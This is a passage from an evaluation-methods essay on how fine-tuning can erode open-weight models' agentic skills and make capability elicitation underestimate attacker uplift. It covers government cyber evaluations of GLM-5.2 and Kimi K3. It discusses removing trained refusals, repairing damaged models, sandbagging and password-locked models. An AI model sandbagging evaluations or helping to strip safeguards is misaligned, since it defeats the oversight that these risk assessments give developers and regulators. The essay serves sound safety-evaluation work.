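The tools helped weaker general models more. On 1,001 questions about choosing promising molecules, they raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score from 58.4% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.5% to 66.2%. On 47 hard chemistry questions, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 79.5% to 81.7%, a difference of one question.

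Wang and colleagues' records of tool use give some idea of how much TxGemma contributed to these gains. The system often used toxicity predictors, which run on TxGemma, for the questions about molecules, but on Humanity's Last Exam it mostly searched Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical papers. Rerunning the tests with only the TxGemma tools removed would show how much TxGemma added.

The general model also has to determine when to call a specialist model and whether its answer is reliable. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reviews biological models and the agents that now call them as tools, and concludes that it is still unclear how an agent should choose the right model for a task or interpret its output. An agent that calls a specialist model because it lacks the knowledge itself may not detect that model's errors.

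| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence on multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in general data | Prediction of ordinary text, and much of instruction following if the share is large | Less training on the field for the same budget | Mixed results in Thede and colleagues' tests, which include multi-turn conversations but no whole tasks |
| Adding tool-use records | Single tool calls | Possible loss of other general skills | Poor recovery of multi-turn tool use in Goedel-Prover |
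| LoRA | Some general knowledge and behaviour | Often less learning in the field | Multi-turn conversations, but no whole tasks |
| Merging with the original model | Most general skills to some extent | Usually part of the gain in the field | Multi-turn conversations; small gains on search tasks from merging checkpoints |
| Preference optimisation after SFT | Instruction following and coverage | A second dataset and another round of training, with erratic results in medicine | Partial recovery in multi-turn conversations |
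| Distillation from the original model | Instruction following | Running a teacher on every training attempt | None in Thinking Machines' repair experiment |
| Distillation from earlier checkpoints | Tasks the agent solved earlier in the same training | Storing and testing checkpoints, and many discarded attempts | Gains in five kinds of agentic task, all with small models |
| Specialist as a tool | All the general model's skills, because its weights don't change | Running two models, and deciding when to trust the specialist | Up to eight tool calls per question, but scored on exam-style questions |

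## How to read an elicitation result when general skill may have been lost

An evaluator may not have time to compare several of these remedies. If they publish one score from one fine-tuned model, readers have to work out what an attacker could do with the same weights. The score will be too low if the fine-tuning damaged the model's general skill, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

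### From a score to a claim about attackers

A worst-case estimate usually rests on an argument like this:

1. The specialised model completed a share X of the whole tasks.
2. The evaluators trained it competently.
3. So an attacker could reach about X.

The conclusion is that an attacker could reach at least X, but not much more. Forgetting doesn't affect the first claim, because the evaluators have built a model that scores X, and a team with similar skills, data and computing power could probably do the same.

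The claim that attackers could not get much further would justify a release, but it depends on what training the model "competently" means. A team can choose good material, keep the test questions out of it and still make the model worse at planning. The result supports the claim only if the training came close to the best an attacker could manage for whole tasks, which is much harder to establish than good data selection.

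Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the evaluators with the people they stand in for. If the evaluators have more labour and more skill, their result should be an upper bound on what those people could do. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than a lone terrorist who might misuse a model. But a stronger team can still end up with a worse model if it does only one training run, with a poor mix of data, while a weaker team does ten and keeps the best.

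Redwood Research also limits its argument to cases where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When either changes, a developer can repeat the tests as training methods improve, as long as the model is still on its own servers, but it loses that option after an open release.

The same essay explains why fine-tuning on a dangerous task should correct some kinds of underperformance, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. A model that sandbags during training gets a lower reward, so the training pushes it to stop. This reasoning applies to lost planning skill only if the training tasks require planning, which one-line questions don't. Evaluators who train on whole tasks, as Wallace and colleagues did for security, have more reason to expect fine-tuning to correct the loss.

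### Why the better of two scores is still a lower bound

The easiest protection is to run the base model on the same tasks and report the higher score. METR (2024) similarly recommends in its elicitation guidelines that evaluators who have several fine-tuned versions or agent set-ups use the one that performs best.

The higher score is still only a lower bound, because an attacker can choose from every version they are able to build:

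attacker's best = max S(v), over all versions v within the attacker's reach

Here S(v) is the share of tasks that version v completes. Besides the base and specialised models, possible versions include a merged model, a repaired model, and a general model that consults the specialist. In the worked example, the better of the base and specialised models scored 23%, but a model with the specialised model's knowledge and the base model's reliability would have scored 41%.

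Using both models can also complete more tasks than using either one alone. Suppose the base model completes 40 of 100 tasks and the specialised model 35, with 20 in common. Someone who tries both completes 55. A second attempt by the base model would also help, so the evaluator should compare the pair with two attempts by the base model. Trying both models helps only if the user can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is to find a flag and much harder when it is to write a sound laboratory plan.

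The bound applies to true success rates, but measured scores include luck. Suppose an evaluator tests ten versions on 100 tasks each, and every version would complete 30% in the long run. If luck is independent across versions, the best of the ten will score about 37% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose a version using one set of tasks and report its score on another. METR separates its tasks this way and treats a much higher score on the first set as a warning sign of overfitting.

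### Controls that would settle a case

The most useful control is to run the same general and agentic tests before and after the training, with the same prompts, tools and limits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran maths tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). An evaluator who used such a prompt only before or only after the training could mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of the training.

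The tests also need enough tasks to distinguish a real loss of skill from chance. Suppose a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 30% after, with one attempt at each of 100 tasks. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least ten points in either direction would turn up about one time in seven. With 400 tasks, it would turn up about one time in 300. Many agentic benchmarks have far fewer than 400 tasks, so evaluators would have to run each task several times, which tells them less than adding new tasks would.

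A version with its refusals removed but no training in the field shows how much of a change comes from willingness. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, apply the general idea by comparing safety-trained models with "helpful-only" ones. Here is an invented case in which the comparison matters:

| Version | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|
| As released | 5% |
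| Refusals removed | 40% |
| Refusals removed, then trained in the field | 34% |

Removing the refusals added 35 points, and the training in the field took away 6. An evaluator who compared only the released and final versions would see a gain of 29 points and wrongly attribute it to the training. Removing refusals can also do some damage, so the version with only the refusals removed needs the general tests as well.

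Another control is to repeat the training with general data mixed in. If the new version learns as much about the field and completes more tasks, the original training caused avoidable damage and its score underestimated what the model could do. The evaluator should add the general data without reducing the amount of material from the field. Otherwise the new version may do worse because it was trained on less of that material, as may have happened with TxGemma-Chat. If the new version does not improve, that is only weak evidence that the original training did no damage, because general data often contains no examples of planning or tool use and so may not preserve those skills.

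Evaluators can also label each failure by its cause. METR uses three labels:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, badly formatted tool calls, and giving up with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as lacking expertise or losing track of the goal.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for a particular task, but the fix might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget.

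Evaluators following these guidelines fix the spurious failures or count them as successes, so some of the damage from fine-tuning would no longer lower the score. But METR classes forgetting the goal and having difficulty using information from earlier in the task as real failures. After a good-faith attempt to fix these, evaluators leave them in the score, even if the evaluators' own fine-tuning caused them. Evaluators could catch this mistake by checking the base model's transcripts. If the base model rarely loses track of its goal and the specialised one often does, the failure is not a limit of the original weights.

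It is easy to add an open-book test that gives both versions the facts the task requires. If the specialised model still completes fewer tasks, the likely cause is poorer execution. However, the test removes one possible advantage of a specialist, knowing what to search for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than other people, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

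Finally, the evaluator should test several checkpoints, because the last one may not be the best, as in Fesser and colleagues' biology experiments. Knowledge can level off while damage to other skills continues.

### What different patterns of results mean

The table applies when the evaluator compares the specialised model with a version that has no refusals and no training in the field. Otherwise, "up" could just mean that the specialised model refuses less often.

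| Field knowledge | General skill | Whole tasks | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Up | The training worked, and the specialised score is the better lower bound. |
| Up | Down | Up | The new knowledge outweighed the damage. A version without the damage would probably score higher still. |
| Up | Down | Flat | A gain and a loss may be cancelling out, so the flat score is poor evidence that training can't help. |
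| Up | Down | Down | The training backfired. The base score is the better lower bound, and the evaluator should try a repair or pair the two models. |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Knowledge was probably not what held the model back, unless the general tests missed a lost skill. |
| Up | Flat | Down | The general tests probably missed something, such as work over many turns. The transcripts should show what. |
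| Flat | Up | Up | Practice with tools helped, and the model may have learned few new facts. |
| Flat | Flat | Up | The model may have learned procedures, or only the format of the test. Tasks from a different source would help tell which. |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The training changed little, so the result says little about what better training could do. |
| Flat | Down | Down | The training did harm and taught nothing measurable. The evaluator should discard this version. |
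| Down | Any | Any | Something probably went wrong in the training or the marking, and the evaluator should check both before drawing a conclusion. |

A result counts as flat only if the evaluator could have detected a change that matters and found none. Nearly every result looks flat on a small test, or on one where the base model already scores zero.

OpenAI's security experiment on gpt-oss can't be assigned to a single row of the table. The score on whole tasks was roughly flat, but OpenAI did not publish before-and-after results for the security version's field knowledge or general skill. The result therefore fits at least three rows, which have quite different implications for an attacker.

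### Would attackers suffer the same loss?

One objection is that this is too cautious. Attackers fine-tune with the same public methods as evaluators, so their models should lose general skill too. Many attackers will also be less careful, and those who never test general skill may not notice the loss. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. By that definition, a model that has lost its usefulness is a failed attack. On this view, a specialised model's 14% is a realistic estimate, and there may be no attacker who could reach 41%.

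But attackers who damage a model by fine-tuning it still have the original weights, and going back to them takes no skill. If the base model completes 23% of tasks with its refusals removed, anyone who can remove them, or download a copy from someone who has, can get 23%. So the objection justifies, at most, reporting the higher of the base and specialised scores and ignoring the possibility that the damage could be repaired.

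Repairs are worth taking seriously because some need little data, time or money. Chung and colleagues recovered most of a model's single tool calls with a hundred records. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a restricted domain. RL often worked too, but less reliably. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

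Besides paying for computing, an attacker has to notice the damage, work out which skill was lost and find suitable data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. Password-locked models are artificial, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. A skill lost through ordinary fine-tuning may differ from both. Chung's repair relied on a program that could check every proof, and it recovered less than half of the model's basic multi-turn score.

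These repairs also took place in harmless fields. This is a smaller limitation, because planning and tool use are general skills that could be retrained without hazardous material. The bigger uncertainty is whether training in biology or chemistry suppresses those skills or erases them, which no study discussed here has tested.

A skilled trainer may be able to avoid the loss of general skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the new model improved at coding, agentic work and security. Z.ai is a leading developer with far more expertise than most attackers would have, so this result shows that the weights could be improved in this way, but not that an ordinary criminal could do it.

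The objection is therefore reasonable if the attacker follows a public tutorial and uses whatever model comes out, but weak if the attacker is skilled and well funded, as Wallace and colleagues assumed. Such a team would almost certainly test its model before and after training, and would try again if the results were poor.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators specify the attacker before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would cover technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Technical sophistication and time matter most when fine-tuning may have caused forgetting, because they determine how many versions of the model an attacker can train and whether the attacker can diagnose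 a bad one. An evaluator could then publish separate estimates for different attackers, such as using the base model's score with refusals removed to represent a low-skilled attacker and the best score from any version to represent a well-funded team.

### When a person does the work

Agentic skill matters much less if a person carries out the task and asks the model only for answers. For example, a model that has become better at tax law and worse at using software is a better assistant for an accountant who only asks it how tax rules apply, even though it would complete fewer tax returns by itself.

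In this kind of use, a person carries out the task, so the specialised model may be more useful than its base even in the row where knowledge goes up and everything else goes down. A lower score on whole tasks can therefore hide an increase in risk, and an agent test would rank the two models wrongly. An uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, is a better test. Zhang lists uplift trials, automated tests and expert red-teaming as the three main ways to evaluate misuse.

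This probably matters more in biology and chemistry than in security, because people do much of the laboratory work by hand, while a model can carry out many computer attacks directly.

Some general skills still affect the quality of advice. Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning could shorten a model's replies by more than a third and make the model less consistent over several turns. This would affect a beginner, who needs complete explanations and sensible answers to follow-up questions, more than an expert who asks one precise question. The trial should therefore use people with about the same experience as the assumed attacker.

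### What current guidance requires

METR's guidelines come closest to addressing forgetting directly. They call for at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency, and say that the model should not be noticeably worse at basic agentic skills than models from previous generations. This comparison would reveal a collapse like Goedel-Prover's, but it could miss a moderate loss in a strong new model, which might still be better than its predecessors. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its own base model would reveal that loss.

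Under the guidelines, evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. An evaluator who had seen the base model outperform the specialised one on tool use could hardly declare this without first trying to restore the lost skill. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

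Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models must use state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise the risk of under-elicitation and at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. It also requires that evaluators get access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the scores.

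Skills lost during the evaluator's own fine-tuning belong on that list, but the Code's appendix on evaluations doesn't mention them. A provider could damage a model by fine-tuning it, then report a low score and still appear to have made a serious effort. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation and the Code's requirement for internal validity should still cover this case. The internal validity requirement should apply since its examples include controlling for confounding variables, varying individual parts of an evaluation and inspecting the model's outputs in detail.

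Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers can use other ways to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's own teams use. It covers choosing a proper baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and recording both positive and negative results. Recording negative results would be especially useful for fine-tuned models, because evaluators can easily dismiss one that scores below its base model as a failed run. If they discard such runs without reporting them, nobody can learn how often fine-tuning makes a model perform worse.

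Casper and colleagues say that no standard procedure exists for testing modified open-weight models, and they list the choice of modifications for a worst-case estimate as an open problem. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, with much less on merging, pruning (removing parts of a model) or training one model on another's output. Results can also depend heavily on training settings, which is another reason not to trust a single run.

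### Evaluations of open models in 2026

The main government evaluations of open-weight models in 2026 did not report any fine-tuning. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and states that it tested no version with the refusals Z.ai had trained into the model removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure misuse through prompting alone.

Removing the refusals would probably have changed the security scores very little, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It is less certain how much further training could have raised the scores. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges in CAISI's tests, compared with 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it had plenty of room to improve.

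AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without elicitation specific to those models, and acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what they can do. "Slightly" is AISI's judgement, because measuring the gap would have required the elicitation it left out. Fine-tuning may still have added only slightly to the results, since OpenAI gained little by training gpt-oss on security.

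AISI's longest published test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that the record of steps alone can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or the agentic skill to sustain a long attack. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the solution to the step where it stalled. If it then completed many more steps, that step was the obstacle. If it soon stalled again on steps it could do separately, a lack of agentic skill would be the better explanation.

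The two institutes also examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block these attempts.

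None of these evaluations involved fine-tuning, so forgetting during elicitation can't have lowered the scores. The scores are still lower bounds, because the evaluators left out possible improvements. They could also serve as a baseline for measuring what changes after fine-tuning. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are much better suited to that comparison than gpt-oss was, because both get well into the network, so a gain or a loss would be visible.

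The average number of steps completed would be a better measure for that comparison than the number of complete attacks. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, even an undamaged copy would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. The evaluator would also have to rerun the original model alongside the new one, because the same model can score differently in two tests. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, but the joint report gives it 24%. A difference that large could easily hide a small effect of training.
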